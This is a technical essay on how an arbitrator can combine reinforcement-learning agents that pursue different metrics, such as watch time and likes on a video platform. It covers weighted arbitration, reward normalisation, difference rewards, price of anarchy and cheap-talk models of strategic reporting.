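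Two years after Arbi-Q, *Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta, Anand and colleagues, 2021) introduced GRACIAS, which allows compromises again. Its arbitrator gives each agent a weight between 0 and 1 that can change from state to state, then picks the action with the highest weighted sum of reported values. If the watch-time agent reports 100, 70 and 20, the arbitrator picks B again when it gives that agent a weight of 0.1 and the like agent a weight of 1. The arbitrator finds such weights by trial and error, using the global reward.

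Gupta and colleagues compared the methods on the bunny task, a racing task and the Atari game Qbert, with five training runs each. When the agents' reward scales didn't match, plain addition converged on poor policies, while GRACIAS learned good ones. Arbi-Q was unaffected by scale, but it learned slowly and its final policies were worse than those of GRACIAS. Simpkins and Isbell had reported that Arbi-Q scored about as well as plain addition when the reward scales matched. Gupta and colleagues noticed that the two learning curves in that paper are plotted on different horizontal scales, and that Arbi-Q had needed orders of magnitude more training.

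Varying the weights by state also seems to help in ways that matching the reward scales does not. In Qbert, plain addition failed to learn a good policy even with the best-matched reward scales Gupta and colleagues could find. In the bunny task, where fixed weights are good enough, plain addition learned slightly faster than GRACIAS at first because it had no weights to learn.

Both repairs require someone to write the global objective as a reward that the arbitrator can observe. An owner with such a reward could train a single learner on it directly. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, a single learner eventually did about as well as GRACIAS, so the main gains from splitting the learner were faster training and the ability to reuse trained agents.

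Neither repair reliably removes the illusion of control. Simpkins and Isbell found that Arbi-Q did equally well with Q-learning and Sarsa agents, and Gupta and colleagues argue that GRACIAS can compensate for Q-learning's overestimates through its weights. But both would fail in the trailer example, because the two Q-learning agents prefer the trailer to E (10 to 8 and 8 to 7). Obeying either agent leads to the trailer, and so does any pair of positive weights. A learned arbitrator can discount an agent that overestimates more than the others, but it can't recover an option that every agent wrongly ranks lower.

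Recent work still relies on arbitrators with their own standard of value. In *World-Model Policy Arbiter for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the arbitrator simulates the outcomes of each candidate policy and scores them with a single value function. This puts policies trained on different objectives on a common scale, but the choice is only as good as the simulation and the value function. *Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning* (2026) reports that a controller with specialised modules and learned arbitration outperformed a centralised network at navigating around a predator.

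### Putting the reports on a common scale

An arbitrator without a global reward can still rescale the reports. Ecoffet and Lehman subtract each agent's average value and divide by how much its values typically vary, a method they call variance voting. For the single decision in the running example, variance voting gives totals of −0.25 for A, 0.54 for B and −0.29 for C. B wins, and multiplying either agent's values by 10 doesn't change the totals. In their simulations, multiplying one moral theory's values by 10 changed the outcome under plain addition but not under variance voting.

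Rescaling makes the result depend on options that nobody wants. Suppose the list also includes video F, which would make the viewer close the app and is worth −100 for watch time and 0 for likes. The watch-time agent's values then vary so much that the differences between its values for A, B and C almost disappear after rescaling. Their totals become −0.17, 1.26 and 1.75, and C wins. Ecoffet and Lehman saw the same effect when they added a "doomsday" action that neither theory would choose. Some flaw of this kind is hard to avoid. A theorem by Bhat, Isbell and Mateas shows that no arbitration rule can be unaffected by scale and also satisfy four other reasonable conditions.

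Developers who train language models on several rewards have run into similar problems. In a common method, GRPO, the model writes several responses to a prompt, and the trainer adds up each response's rewards before normalising the totals. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this discards information. With two responses and two pass-or-fail rewards, totals of 0 and 1 produce the same training signal as totals of 0 and 2 (−0.71 and 0.71), although passing both tests is better than passing one. GDPO normalises each reward before adding, which doubles the signal when the totals are 0 and 2. It raised accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition by up to 6.3% over GRPO for one small model and 2.3% for another.

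Even then, a metric's weight may not reflect its real influence. Liu and colleagues found that models often pursue an easy reward at the expense of a hard one that has a larger weight. Their solution is to count the easy reward only after the model reaches a set level on the hard one. Three other papers from 2026 found further limits:

- *Make Sparse Rewards Count* shows that a reward's influence after normalisation depends on how often it varies between responses to the same prompt. On a video platform, this would weaken rare signals such as likes.
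- *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* shows that positively correlated rewards strengthen each other in the sum, so likes and shares could together count for more than their weights suggest.
- *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* finds ordinary normalisation fragile for yes-or-no rewards and for rewards with extreme values, and replaces it with a method that limits how far such values can distort the result.

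### Telling honest errors from exaggeration

The illusion of control and mismatched scales mislead the arbitrator even though each agent reports exactly what it estimated. In strategic exaggeration, an agent reports a value different from its estimate, but it can learn to do this without intending to deceive.

Ecoffet and Lehman observed misleading reports when they let their moral agents vote instead of reading the agents' values directly. Each agent had a limited voting budget and learned to use it to best serve its own theory. In one test, the system could push a man, redirect the trolley toward two people, or do nothing and let it hit a larger group. If that group has five people, the utilitarian agent values these options at −1, −2 and −5, and the other agent values them at −4, −1 and 0. Redirecting the trolley has the best total, −3 against −5 for each alternative, but is neither agent's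 favourite. The trained agents voted for their favourites, and the agent with more weight got its choice. Apart from minor artefacts, redirecting the trolley never won in these votes. It did win under variance voting when the two theories had similar weights, because that method uses the agents' learned values directly, so the agents cannot vote tactically.

An owner who can inspect the agents' values can rule out exaggeration. If the owner sees only the reports, they have to look for other evidence, which differs depending on what made the values misleading.

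| Cause | What the watch-time agent reports | What the platform then observes |
|---|---|---|
| Biased learning | 10 for the trailer | 7, because B follows |
| Incomparable scales | 100, 70 and 20 | Exactly what the agent predicted, in its own unit |
| Strategic exaggeration | 10, 0 and 0 | 10, because A wins |

Comparing predictions with results exposes biased learning, since the trailer repeatedly falls 3 short of its prediction, but it can't reveal a scale problem, because the predictions are then accurate. To fix a scale problem, somebody has to decide how much a unit of each metric is worth to the platform.

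The comparison can also miss strategic exaggeration. The false report in the running example is accurate about A, which is the only video that viewers see. To catch the exaggeration, the platform would have to show B occasionally, measure the watch time itself, and find that B earned 7 instead of the reported 0. The platform could also collect some reports that have no effect on what it shows. An agent that exaggerates only to influence the decision would have no reason to exaggerate in these reports, while biased learning and mismatched scales would produce the same numbers as before. But an agent that could tell which reports affected the decision would be honest only in the ones that didn't.

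## Why not reward every agent for the global objective?

The simplest way to stop agents from exaggerating is to reward each for the global objective instead of its own metric, as Alibaba did with Taobao's two search engines. In the running example, the watch-time agent would no longer gain by reporting 10, 0, 0.

The platform has to base the reward on measured results. If it rewarded the watch-time agent for the sum of the reports, the agent could raise its reward without limit by reporting ever higher numbers for every video.

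Even with a measured reward, honesty is an agent's best strategy only if the other agent is honest too, which is the weak form of truthfulness. Suppose the like agent falsely reports 0, 0, 10. If the watch-time agent is honest, C wins and both agents get 10. The watch-time agent does better by reporting 13 for B, because B then wins and both get 13.

The agents can also get stuck with A when both would gain from B. Suppose again that reports must lie between 0 and 10 and that ties go to A, and that both agents happen to report 10, 0, 0. Either agent alone can cut A's total from 20 to 10 and raise B's to 10, but the tie still goes to A, so neither can bring about B without the other.

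A shared reward does rule out endless rounds of exaggeration, because it creates a *potential game*. In such a game, a single function of everyone's actions, the potential, changes by exactly as much as an agent's payoff when that agent alone changes its action. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) explains that agents who change their actions one at a time, and only when they gain, can't return to an earlier combination of actions, so they end up at an equilibrium. Here the potential is the global objective itself. Each improving change must raise the total from 10 to 11 or 13, or from 11 to 13, so the agents stop after at most two changes, though they may still stop at A.

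Shared rewards have three larger problems. In a big system, an agent's reward mostly reflects what the other agents did. The owner may be unable to measure the global objective. And an agent that belongs to another firm may not accept the reward.

### A signal that gets lost among many agents

Suppose 100 agents choose videos for different parts of a platform, and the global objective is the sum of their contributions. The contributions vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 2 points, or a variance of 4. Variances of independent quantities add, so the total has a variance of 400.

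One agent has to find out which of two options is better, and the better one adds 1 point. After *n* trials of each option, its estimate of the difference has a standard error of √(2 × variance ÷ *n*). To reduce this to half a point, the agent needs 32 trials of each option if it sees its own contribution and 3,200 if it sees only the total. With two agents instead of 100, the shared reward would only double the trials needed.

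Noise also slows policy-gradient learning, in which an agent adjusts its parameters in the direction that seems to raise its reward. *Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the variance of these adjustments grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents. *Assigning Credit with Partial Reward Decoupling in Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) derives an upper bound on the variance that grows in the same way. Larger teams may therefore need to average more data for each adjustment.

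A cleverer learning algorithm can't fully solve the problem. Bagnell and Ng (2005), in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, proved this with a simple case in which each of *n* agents has two actions, one worth 1 point and the other worth 0. The learner sees only the average. A single trial has *n* + 1 possible results, so *m* trials have at most (*n* + 1)^*m*, and the learner can end up with at most that many different plans. If the correct actions are random, any one plan gets about half of them right, and its chance of getting nearly all of them right shrinks exponentially with *n*. To come reliably close to the best plan, the learner therefore needs at least this many trials in the worst case:

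*m* ≥ (0.32*n* − 1.39) / ln(*n* + 1)

For a city with 100,000 traffic lights and one trial a day, the formula gives about 2,780 days, or more than seven years. If each light received its own reward, one day would be enough in this simple case, because a single try shows whether an action is worth 1 or 0. Bagnell and Ng also studied a more general case where rewards are initially unknown and neighbouring agents affect each other. With local rewards and enough exploration, the number of trials needed grows only with the logarithm of *n*.

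Local rewards work in the simple case because the lights don't affect each other, so a light that raises its own reward also raises the total. But the two video agents compete for the same slot, and rewarding each for its own metric gave them an incentive to exaggerate.

### Rewarding the difference an agent makes

*An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert and Tumer, 1999), written at NASA, develops a theory of how to choose rewards for many learning agents, later called the theory of collectives. Its two main concepts describe how well a reward matches the global objective and how easily an agent can learn from it.

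A system is *factored* if an agent that raises its own reward always raises the global objective too, provided the others don't change their actions. Write *G* for the global objective, *g* for the agent's reward, *a* and *a′* for two of its possible actions, and *b* for the actions of everyone else. The system is factored if, for every agent and all such actions,

*g*(*a*, *b*) ≥ *g*(*a′*, *b*) exactly when *G*(*a*, *b*) ≥ *G*(*a′*, *b*)

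The watch-time agent's own metric fails this test, because switching from B to A raises it from 7 to 10 but lowers the total from 13 to 11. It fails even though the two agents' metrics add up to the global objective. Wolpert and Tumer give the example of rush-hour traffic, where drivers who each minimise their own travel time can produce a jam that increases total travel time.

*Learnability* is how much an agent's reward changes when the agent changes its action, divided by how much it changes when the other agents change theirs. A shared reward is always factored, but its learnability is poor in a large system. A reward that depends only on the agent's own action has perfect learnability but may not be factored. Suppose the global objective is the product of two numbers, *a* and *b*, chosen by different agents. Raising *a* helps if *b* is positive and hurts if *b* is negative, so no reward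 based on *a* alone can be factored.

Difference rewards are a compromise that keeps the system factored. They subtract from the global objective some baseline *h* that doesn't depend on the agent's own action:

*D*(*a*, *b*) = *G*(*a*, *b*) − *h*(*b*)

The proof takes one line. If the agent switches from *a′* to *a* while the others keep to *b*, the baseline cancels out:

*D*(*a*, *b*) − *D*(*a′*, *b*) = *G*(*a*, *b*) − *G*(*a′*, *b*)

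The agent's reward therefore changes by exactly as much as the global objective *G*. This makes the game a potential game with *G* as its potential, so difference rewards have the same equilibria as a shared reward, including any bad ones.

Wolpert and Tumer's best-known baseline is the value the global objective would have if a fixed default, such as doing nothing, replaced the agent's action. Subtracting this baseline from the global objective gives the *Wonderful Life utility*, named after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would be like without him. The *Aristocrat utility* instead subtracts the average value of the global objective over the agent's possible actions. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* (Tumer and Wolpert, 2003) shows that, under mild approximations, subtracting this average gives the highest learnability of any difference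 reward.

In the running example, a platform without the watch-time agent or its metric would show C, which is worth 8 in likes, so the Wonderful Life baseline is 8. If the Aristocrat average gives the three videos equal weight, its baseline is 11.33. When the like agent is honest, the watch-time agent can make any of the videos win, with these rewards:

| Video shown | Own metric | Shared reward | Wonderful Life | Aristocrat |
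|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 11 | 3 | −0.33 |
| B | 7 | 13 | 5 | 1.67 |
| C | 2 | 10 | 2 | −1.33 |

Only the agent's own metric favours A. The other rewards all favour B, and by the same margin of 2 points over A.

Subtracting a baseline helps when there are many agents. With the 100 independent agents, subtracting the other 99 agents' contributions leaves exactly the agent's own contribution, and 32 trials are enough again. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) proves that in policy-gradient learning, difference rewards reduce the variance of the adjustments without changing their average. Designers can get a similar effect by leaving out the values of agents that a given agent doesn't influence. *Structured Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives an upper bound on the variance that falls in proportion to the number of agents left out.

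### What happened when agents learned from these rewards

*Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* (Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, 1999) compared rewards on a version of the El Farol bar problem, a standard puzzle about crowding. Each week, 168 agents choose which one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with *x* visitors is worth *x* · exp(−*x*/6), which is highest with 6 visitors and close to zero when the bar is packed. The global objective is the total over the seven nights. There are far too many agents to have only 6 each night, so the best outcome puts 6 on each of six nights and the other 132 on the remaining night.

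The agents followed a simple learning rule, estimating the reward for each night and increasingly favouring the nights with high estimates. In a typical run, the total after 2,000 weeks was 13.05 with the Wonderful Life utility, 6.01 with the shared reward, and 3.25 with a third reward that divided each night's value equally among its visitors. Agents with the shared reward took 6,500 weeks to reach the best outcome, more than 30 times as long as agents with the Wonderful Life utility.

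Equal division did worst even though the agents' rewards added up exactly to the global objective. Under this rule, a visitor gets more on a quieter night, so the agents spread out until about 24 attend each night. Under the Wonderful Life utility, an agent on a night with 24 visitors gets about −0.06, because the night would be worth more without it. An agent on a night with 132 visitors gets almost exactly zero, because that night is already so crowded that one more visitor makes almost no difference. Agents therefore do better by joining the crowded night and staying away from the other nights.

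The choice of baseline matters too. Tumer and Wolpert had up to 1,000 agents each decide whether to include one faulty measuring device in a set, with the goal of making the set's errors cancel out. With 1,000 devices, agents using the Aristocrat utility did up to 20 times better than a search that tried random selections and kept the best. Agents with the shared reward struggled to learn. As the number of devices grew, only agents using the Aristocrat utility made good use of the extra ones, while results with the Wonderful Life utility improved at about the same rate as random choice.

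In *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari (2003) tested agents that each placed one of 20 items in a bin, with the goal of using as few bins as possible. With the Wonderful Life utility, 72% of runs came within one bin of the best result, compared with none under the shared reward. In another test, agents chose music formats. Replacing an agent's choice with "all formats" in the Wonderful Life baseline worked far better than replacing it with "no formats", although both rewards are factored. The "no formats" default is closer to how economists usually measure a participant's contribution.

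A baseline can also mislead agents if the designer overlooks some of an agent's influence. Wolpert and Tumer built a version of the bar problem in which two followers always go on the same night as their leader. Suppose the global objective is 1 if all three go on night 1 and 0 if all three go on night 0. Its formula also assigns a value, say 3, to the impossible case in which the leader goes on night 0 and the followers go on night 1. If the baseline moves only the leader to night 0, the leader's reward is 1 − 3 = −2 for choosing night 1 and 0 for choosing night 0, so the leader learns the wrong choice. The proof that difference rewards are factored doesn't apply here, because the leader's action changes the baseline through its followers.

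Wolpert and Tumer corrected this during the run by checking which agents' attendance moved together and adding those agents to the baseline. In the worst-case version, performance fell for 500 weeks before the correction, then quickly rose to the best possible level. A video platform would face a similar problem if the watch-time agent's choices changed which videos the like agent could offer later in the session.

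### Objectives that are hard to measure

A shared reward requires measuring the whole system, while a difference reward sometimes requires less information. In the bar problem, an agent can compute its Wonderful Life utility from the attendance on its own night, but computing the shared reward requires the attendance on all seven nights.

In the running example, the platform can measure 7 for watch time and 6 for likes after showing B, but it doesn't observe the 8 that C would have earned in likes. It has to estimate this baseline or take it from the like agent's report, as the Clarke payment does. An error in the baseline doesn't affect the watch-time agent's incentives as long as the agent can't influence the error. If the platform used 9 instead of 8, the agent would still get more for B (4) than for A (2).

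An error in the global objective itself is more serious. If the platform wants satisfied viewers, a reward based on minutes and likes only gets the agents to agree on the wrong goal. Direct evidence of satisfaction is scarce. Kuaishou's questionnaire gets less than one response per 10,000 views, so an agent that needed 3,200 responses for each option would need more than 32 million views of each.

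### Agents that belong to someone else

Suppose separate firms own the watch-time and like agents, and the platform pays them in dollars. Paying each firm the full value of the decision would cost the platform $26 if it chose B, which earns only $13. Splitting the value equally is affordable and still rewards honesty, since each firm gets $6.50 for B and $5.50 for A. But this works only if the firms have no other income from their own metrics and good predictions cost them nothing.

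*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) proves that when team members put in costly effort that nobody else can observe, no rule that always divides exactly what the team produces can give every member the incentive to make an efficient effort. Suppose a team has two firms, each unit of effort by either firm adds $10 to revenue, and *e* units cost the firm *e*²/2 dollars. The efficient amount is 10 units each, which brings in $200, costs $100 and leaves a surplus of $100. If the firms split the revenue equally, each gets only $5 per unit and stops at 5 units. Revenue is then $100 and costs are $25, so the surplus falls to $75.

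The proof starts from the fact that efficient effort requires each member to gain a full dollar for every dollar it adds to the team's output. But if the payments always add up to the output, an extra dollar of output raises total payments by only one dollar, so several members can't each gain a full dollar. Border points out in *Moral hazard in teams* that this argument covers only smooth sharing rules, and that rules with sudden jumps need a longer proof.

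Holmstrom's solution is an owner who doesn't have to pay out exactly what the team produces. In the example, the owner could give each firm all the revenue minus a fixed fee of $100. Both firms then put in 10 units of effort, and each receives $100. If one firm puts in only 9 units, revenue and each firm's payment drop by $10, and the owner keeps the remaining $10. This has two drawbacks. The owner profits when the team falls short, and each firm bears the risk of the other's bad luck. With 100 independent firms, the variance of each payment would be 100 times that of a firm's own contribution.

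The theorem is less restrictive when the owner can measure several kinds of output. *Joint Production in Teams* shows that there is almost always an efficient rule that pays out exactly what the team produces if the number of output measures is greater than the total number of dimensions in the members' choices divided by one less than the number of members. For two firms that each choose one level of effort, this condition requires at least three measures, so watch time and likes alone would not meet it.

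An owner who trains all the agents has no such budget to balance, because reward in training is only a number. The owner can give each of 100 agents the full total, or use difference rewards that add up to something else. In the running example, the Wonderful Life utilities for B are 5 for the watch-time agent and 3 for the like agent, which add up to 8 instead of 13. Garrido-Merchán notes that the *Shapley value*, which averages an agent's contribution over every order in which the team could have formed, always divides the total exactly. In one example from that paper, three agents produce a total of 14. Their difference rewards are 6, 6 and 3, which add up to 15, while their Shapley values add up to 14. But computing exact Shapley values requires considering every subset of the team, and training doesn't need the rewards to add up to the total.

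Wolpert and Tumer conclude that designers of such systems don't need auctions or other mechanisms for eliciting honesty, because they control what the agents pursue. That is reasonable for agents that one owner trains on a measurable objective, but it doesn't help a platform that buys predictions from firms with their own goals.

### The cost of leaving local objectives alone

An owner who can't change the agents' rewards can still work out how much the local objectives worsen the overall result. Economists and computer scientists measure this with the *price of anarchy*, the best possible result divided by the result in the worst equilibrium. When the goal is to minimise the result, the ratio is inverted, so a higher number always means a bigger loss.

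The standard example is a road network named after the economist Arthur Pigou. Drivers choose between two roads. The first always takes one hour, and the second takes *x* hours when a fraction *x* of the drivers use it. The second road is never slower, so everyone takes it, and everyone spends an hour. A planner would send half the drivers down each road. Half would then take an hour and the other half 30 minutes, for an average of 0.75 hours. The price of anarchy is 1/0.75, or 4/3.

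No road network in which each travel time is a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to traffic does worse than 4/3. A proof for Pigou's roads shows the general idea. Let *C*(*x*) = *x*² + 1 − *x* be the average time when a fraction *x* of drivers take the second road in equilibrium, and let *y* be the fraction a planner would choose. Drivers already use the fastest road available, so following the planner's routes at current travel times would not save time:

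*C*(*x*) ≤ *yx* + 1 − *y*

Since (*y* − *x*/2)² can't be negative, *yx* is at most *y*² + *x*²/4, so *C*(*x*) ≤ *C*(*y*) + *x*²/4. Because *x*² is at most *C*(*x*), the equilibrium cost is at most 4/3 of the planner's cost.

Proofs of this kind also cover agents that keep learning and never settle into an equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán explains that the same limit applies to their average cost if, over time, each agent does at least as well as it would have done with its best fixed choice.

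A toll can remove the loss on Pigou's roads. If drivers on the second road pay a toll worth *x* hours, their travel time and toll together come to 2*x* hours. Drivers compare this total with the one hour on the first road, and half of them choose each road, as the planner wanted. The toll equals the delay that one more driver causes the others. Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025), in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, describe the Clarke payment in similar terms, as a charge for the harm that an agent's participation does to the others.

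When agents pursue their own metrics and submit reports between 0 and 10, the price of anarchy in the running example is 13/11 (about 1.18) if ties go to A and 1.3 if ties go to C. The loss can be much larger in other systems. In the bar problem, agents that divided each night's value equally achieved about a quarter as much as agents with the Wonderful Life utility.

Garrido-Merchán recommends calculating the price of anarchy before blaming the learning algorithm for poor results. If the platform settles ties in favour of A and gets 11, the agents have learned to play the game well, and more training won't raise the result to 13. If it gets 10, at least one agent could still benefit from changing its report.

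## How much can be learned from an agent that is free to say anything?

Suppose the platform cannot change what its agents want, does not pay them, and has not promised to use their reports in any particular way. After receiving the reports, it does whatever it judges best. Economists call communication in this setting *cheap talk*. According to *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), such messages are free to send, do not commit the sender to any action, and cannot be verified.

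An arbitrator that acts as it sees fit will not take reports at face value, so exaggeration may gain an agent nothing. But the arbitrator may learn nothing either. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of a firm that asks job applicants how good they are. They all say they are good, so the firm learns nothing from their answers.

The same can happen in the running example. Suppose the arbitrator knows everything except the watch-time value of B, which is equally likely to be 7 or 2. If it is 7, B is best for the platform with a total of 13. If it is 2, B's total is 8 and A is best with 11. The watch-time agent wants A in both cases, so it sends whatever message makes A most likely, and the arbitrator learns nothing from it. The arbitrator expects a total of 10.5 from B, which is less than A's 11, so it shows A.

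Now suppose instead that the arbitrator thinks the watch-time agent's values for A, B and C are either 10, 7 and 2 or the reverse, 2, 7 and 10. The totals are 11, 13 and 10 in the first case and 3, 13 and 18 in the second, so the platform wants B in the first case and C in the second. An agent with values of 10, 7 and 2 would prefer A, but no message will get it A. It gets B, worth 7, if it is honest and C, worth 2, if it lies. An agent with the reversed values gets its favourite, C, by being honest. Both therefore tell the truth, and the platform always gets the best video.

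### One sender and a sliding scale

Most conflicts lie between these two cases. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a sender can convey when its interests partly match the receiver's. In the standard example, the state θ, which could stand for the video length that suits a viewer best, is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The receiver picks an action *y* and loses (*y* − θ)². The sender knows θ but wants the action to be θ + *b*, so it loses (*y* − θ − *b*)².

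The sender can't credibly report the exact state. If the receiver believed the report, the sender would add *b* to the true figure. If the receiver subtracted *b* to compensate, the sender would add 2*b*, and so on. Crawford and Sobel showed that in equilibrium the sender reveals only which of several intervals contains the state.

Let the cutoffs between the intervals be *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on, with *a*₀ = 0 and *a*ₙ = 1 for *n* intervals. When the receiver learns the interval, its best action is the midpoint. A sender whose state is exactly at a cutoff must be indifferent between the two neighbouring messages, since otherwise senders just to one side of the cutoff would switch. Its preferred action, *a*ᵢ + *b*, therefore lies halfway between the two midpoints:

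*a*ᵢ + *b* = ½ · [(*a*ᵢ₋₁ + *a*ᵢ)/2 + (*a*ᵢ + *a*ᵢ₊₁)/2]

Rearranging gives

*a*ᵢ₊₁ − *a*ᵢ = (*a*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ₋₁) + 4*b*

Each interval is 4*b* longer than the one before. If the first has length *x*, the *n* lengths add up to *nx* + 2*bn*(*n* − 1), which must equal 1. Since *x* has to be positive, *n* messages are possible only if 2*bn*(*n* − 1) is less than 1.

With *b* = 0.05, this expression is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so at most three messages are possible. The first interval has length 0.4/3, or about 0.133.

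| Message | States | Receiver's action |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.133 | 0.067 |
| Middle | 0.133 to 0.467 | 0.300 |
| High | 0.467 to 1 | 0.733 |

At the upper cutoff, the sender wants an action of 0.517, halfway between 0.300 and 0.733. The high message covers more than half the range because the sender is always tempted to claim a higher state. A high claim therefore has to be vague enough that the receiver's response would overshoot what a sender in the middle interval wants.

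The sender can use two distinct messages only if 4*b* < 1. Once *b* reaches 0.25, the sender can convey nothing, even though the two sides still have a lot in common.

The sender also suffers from its lack of credibility. With *b* = 0.05 and three messages, the receiver's average loss is 0.0159, compared with 0.0833 if it learned nothing. The sender's average loss is 0.0184. If the sender could commit to telling the truth, its loss would fall to 0.0025 and the receiver's to zero.

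Lecture slides from Columbia University state a theorem that an equilibrium exists for every number of messages up to the maximum. With *b* = 0.05, the maximum is three, but the two sides could also settle on two messages with a cutoff at 0.4, or on a single message that conveys no information.

### Two senders with different biases

With a second informed agent, the arbitrator can compare reports. The economists Vijay Krishna and John Morgan observed that if both agents know θ and both want a higher action, the arbitrator can use the lower report. When one agent is honest, the other gains nothing by exaggerating and would lose by reporting too little. But the agents could also agree to both exaggerate, and neither would want to break the agreement.

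Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, found that when a decision has several dimensions, two senders can almost always reveal everything they know, however much their interests conflict with the receiver's. This works because the receiver can consult each sender only in a direction where that sender's interests don't conflict with its own.

Suppose the platform must choose how long and how funny a viewer's videos should be, and both agents know the best setting. The watch-time agent wants length set 3 points above the platform's best but agrees with the platform on humour. The like agent agrees on length but wants humour set 2 points higher. The platform should ask the like agent about length and the watch-time agent about humour. If losses are quadratic, as before, either agent would only make itself worse off by giving a false figure.

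The method also works when neither agent is neutral about either dimension. Suppose the watch-time agent wants length to be 3 points higher and humour 1 point higher, while the like agent wants length 1 point higher and humour 2 points higher. The platform then asks for two combinations:

- the like agent reports 3 × length + humour
- the watch-time agent reports length + 2 × humour

If the best setting is 4 for length and 5 for humour, the like agent's honest report is 17 and the watch-time agent's is 14, and solving the two equations gives 4 and 5. The watch-time agent's ideal setting is 7 and 6, so its loss is 10 when both report honestly. If it reports 19 instead, the solution is 3 for length and 8 for humour, and its loss rises to 20. Reporting 9 would also give it a loss of 20. The like agent's report fixes 3 × length + humour, so the watch-time agent can move the decision only at right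 angles to its own bias, and every such move takes the decision further from its ideal setting.

The only requirement is that the biases do not lie along the same line. If they are nearly parallel, though, the two questions are nearly the same, and a small error in either answer can cause a large error in the decision.

Battaglini's 1999 draft of the paper examines what happens when an expert sometimes mistakenly observes a state unrelated to the true one. With a one-dimensional decision, even a tiny chance of such a mistake rules out every equilibrium in which both experts report truthfully. The two-dimensional method still works, because any pair of answers corresponds to some possible state, so the receiver never has to decide which expert to disbelieve.

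Battaglini also considers collusion. In the simpler example, both agents would be better off if length and humour were each 1 point too high. The watch-time agent's loss would fall from 9 to 5 and the like agent's from 4 to 2. Each would have to exaggerate the figure that the other cares about. But if the watch-time agent kept its side of the deal, the like agent could report the true length and cut its own loss to 1. Battaglini proves that with quadratic losses, no such agreement holds if the agents are free to break it. A binding contract or a single firm that owned both agents could still enforce one.

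### When the options run out

The two-dimensional method assumes that the receiver can carry out any combination of answers. Ambrus and Takahashi (2008), in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, point out that real decisions usually have limits, and give a government budget as an example. A page with ten slots for long, funny and news videos is limited in the same way.

Suppose the best page has six long videos, three funny ones and one news video. The watch-time agent wants more long videos and the like agent wants more funny ones, and each would take the extra slots equally from the other two kinds. Under Battaglini's method, the like agent reports the number of long videos and the watch-time agent reports the number of funny ones. If the like agent honestly reports six and the watch-time agent reports seven, the page would need 13 slots, but it has only ten. The platform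 then has to show some other page, which the watch-time agent might prefer to the page that honest reports would produce.

Ambrus and Takahashi prove that full honesty is possible only if, for every pair of conflicting reports, the receiver has a response that would deter whichever sender was lying. Such responses always exist when the biases are small relative to the range of options. For arbitrarily large biases, they exist only if some option is the worst for both senders. On the ten-slot page, ten news videos is the worst option for both.

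Filling the page with news after every small disagreement would be drastic, especially if the agents sometimes make honest mistakes. *Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk* (Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger, 2019) shows that milder responses are enough in cases like this. Under its "min rule", applied here, both agents report a whole page, and the final page uses the lower of their two numbers for long videos and for funny videos, with news filling the rest. If the like agent honestly reports six long and three funny videos while the watch-time agent reports eight and one, the page gets six long videos, one funny video and three news videos. The watch-time agent has gained no long videos and has made the page worse for the viewer.

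Without news videos, the agents want exactly opposite things and have no worst option in common. Battaglini's condition for this one-dimensional case allows full honesty only if the two biases add up to at most half the range, which is five slots here. The fully honest equilibrium also breaks down if the agents occasionally make mistakes.

Whether full honesty is possible also depends on the shape of the set of options. If the options form a disc with a radius of 1 and the two senders' biases point in different directions, full honesty is impossible once either bias is larger than 1. Smaller biases allow it only if the receiver sometimes reacts sharply to tiny disagreements. Ambrus and Takahashi show that extra rounds of conversation don't make full honesty possible when the biases are large. They also show that, under mild conditions, two senders whose biases are not exactly opposite can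 always convey some information about a decision with several dimensions, however large the biases. By contrast, a single sender with a large enough bias conveys nothing on the sliding scale.

The arbitrator also needs to know which way each agent is biased. Meyer and colleagues show that if the arbitrator is unsure, its response to conflicting reports must deter lying for every direction of bias it considers possible. This requirement is hard to meet with learned agents, whose preferences the owner may not know precisely.

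The assumption that both agents know the best setting may be the hardest one for a video platform to meet. The platform would ask the like agent about length because that agent has no stake in it, but the watch-time agent may be the only one that knows the answer.

### Letting the agents decide

If reports lose so much information, the owner could hand over the decision. In the sliding-scale example with *b* = 0.05, a sender that made the choice itself would pick θ + *b*, which costs the receiver *b*², or 0.0025. Asking for a report costs at least 0.0159. With *n* messages, the receiver's average loss is

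1/(12*n*²) + *b*²(*n*² − 1)/3

This is larger than *b*² whenever *n* is at least 2, so in this example the receiver does better by delegating whenever the sender could tell it anything useful. Delegation remains better until *b* reaches about 0.29, after which the receiver should ignore the sender and choose 0.5.

Delegation is harder to judge when several agents' decisions have to fit together. Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008), in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, studied a firm with two divisions, such as a video company with a separate app in each of two countries. Each division has a decision *d* to make and a local condition θ that only its manager knows. Division 1 loses

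(*d*₁ − θ₁)² + δ(*d*₁ − *d*₂)²

and division 2's loss has the same form. The first term is the cost of a decision that doesn't suit local conditions. The second is the cost of decisions that don't match, and δ sets how much that matters. Each manager gives a weight of λ to their own division's loss and 1 − λ to the other's, where λ ranges from 0.5 (no bias) to 1 (complete self-interest). Either the managers report to a headquarters that minimises the total loss, or they talk to each other and then make their own decisions. In both cases, talk is cheap.

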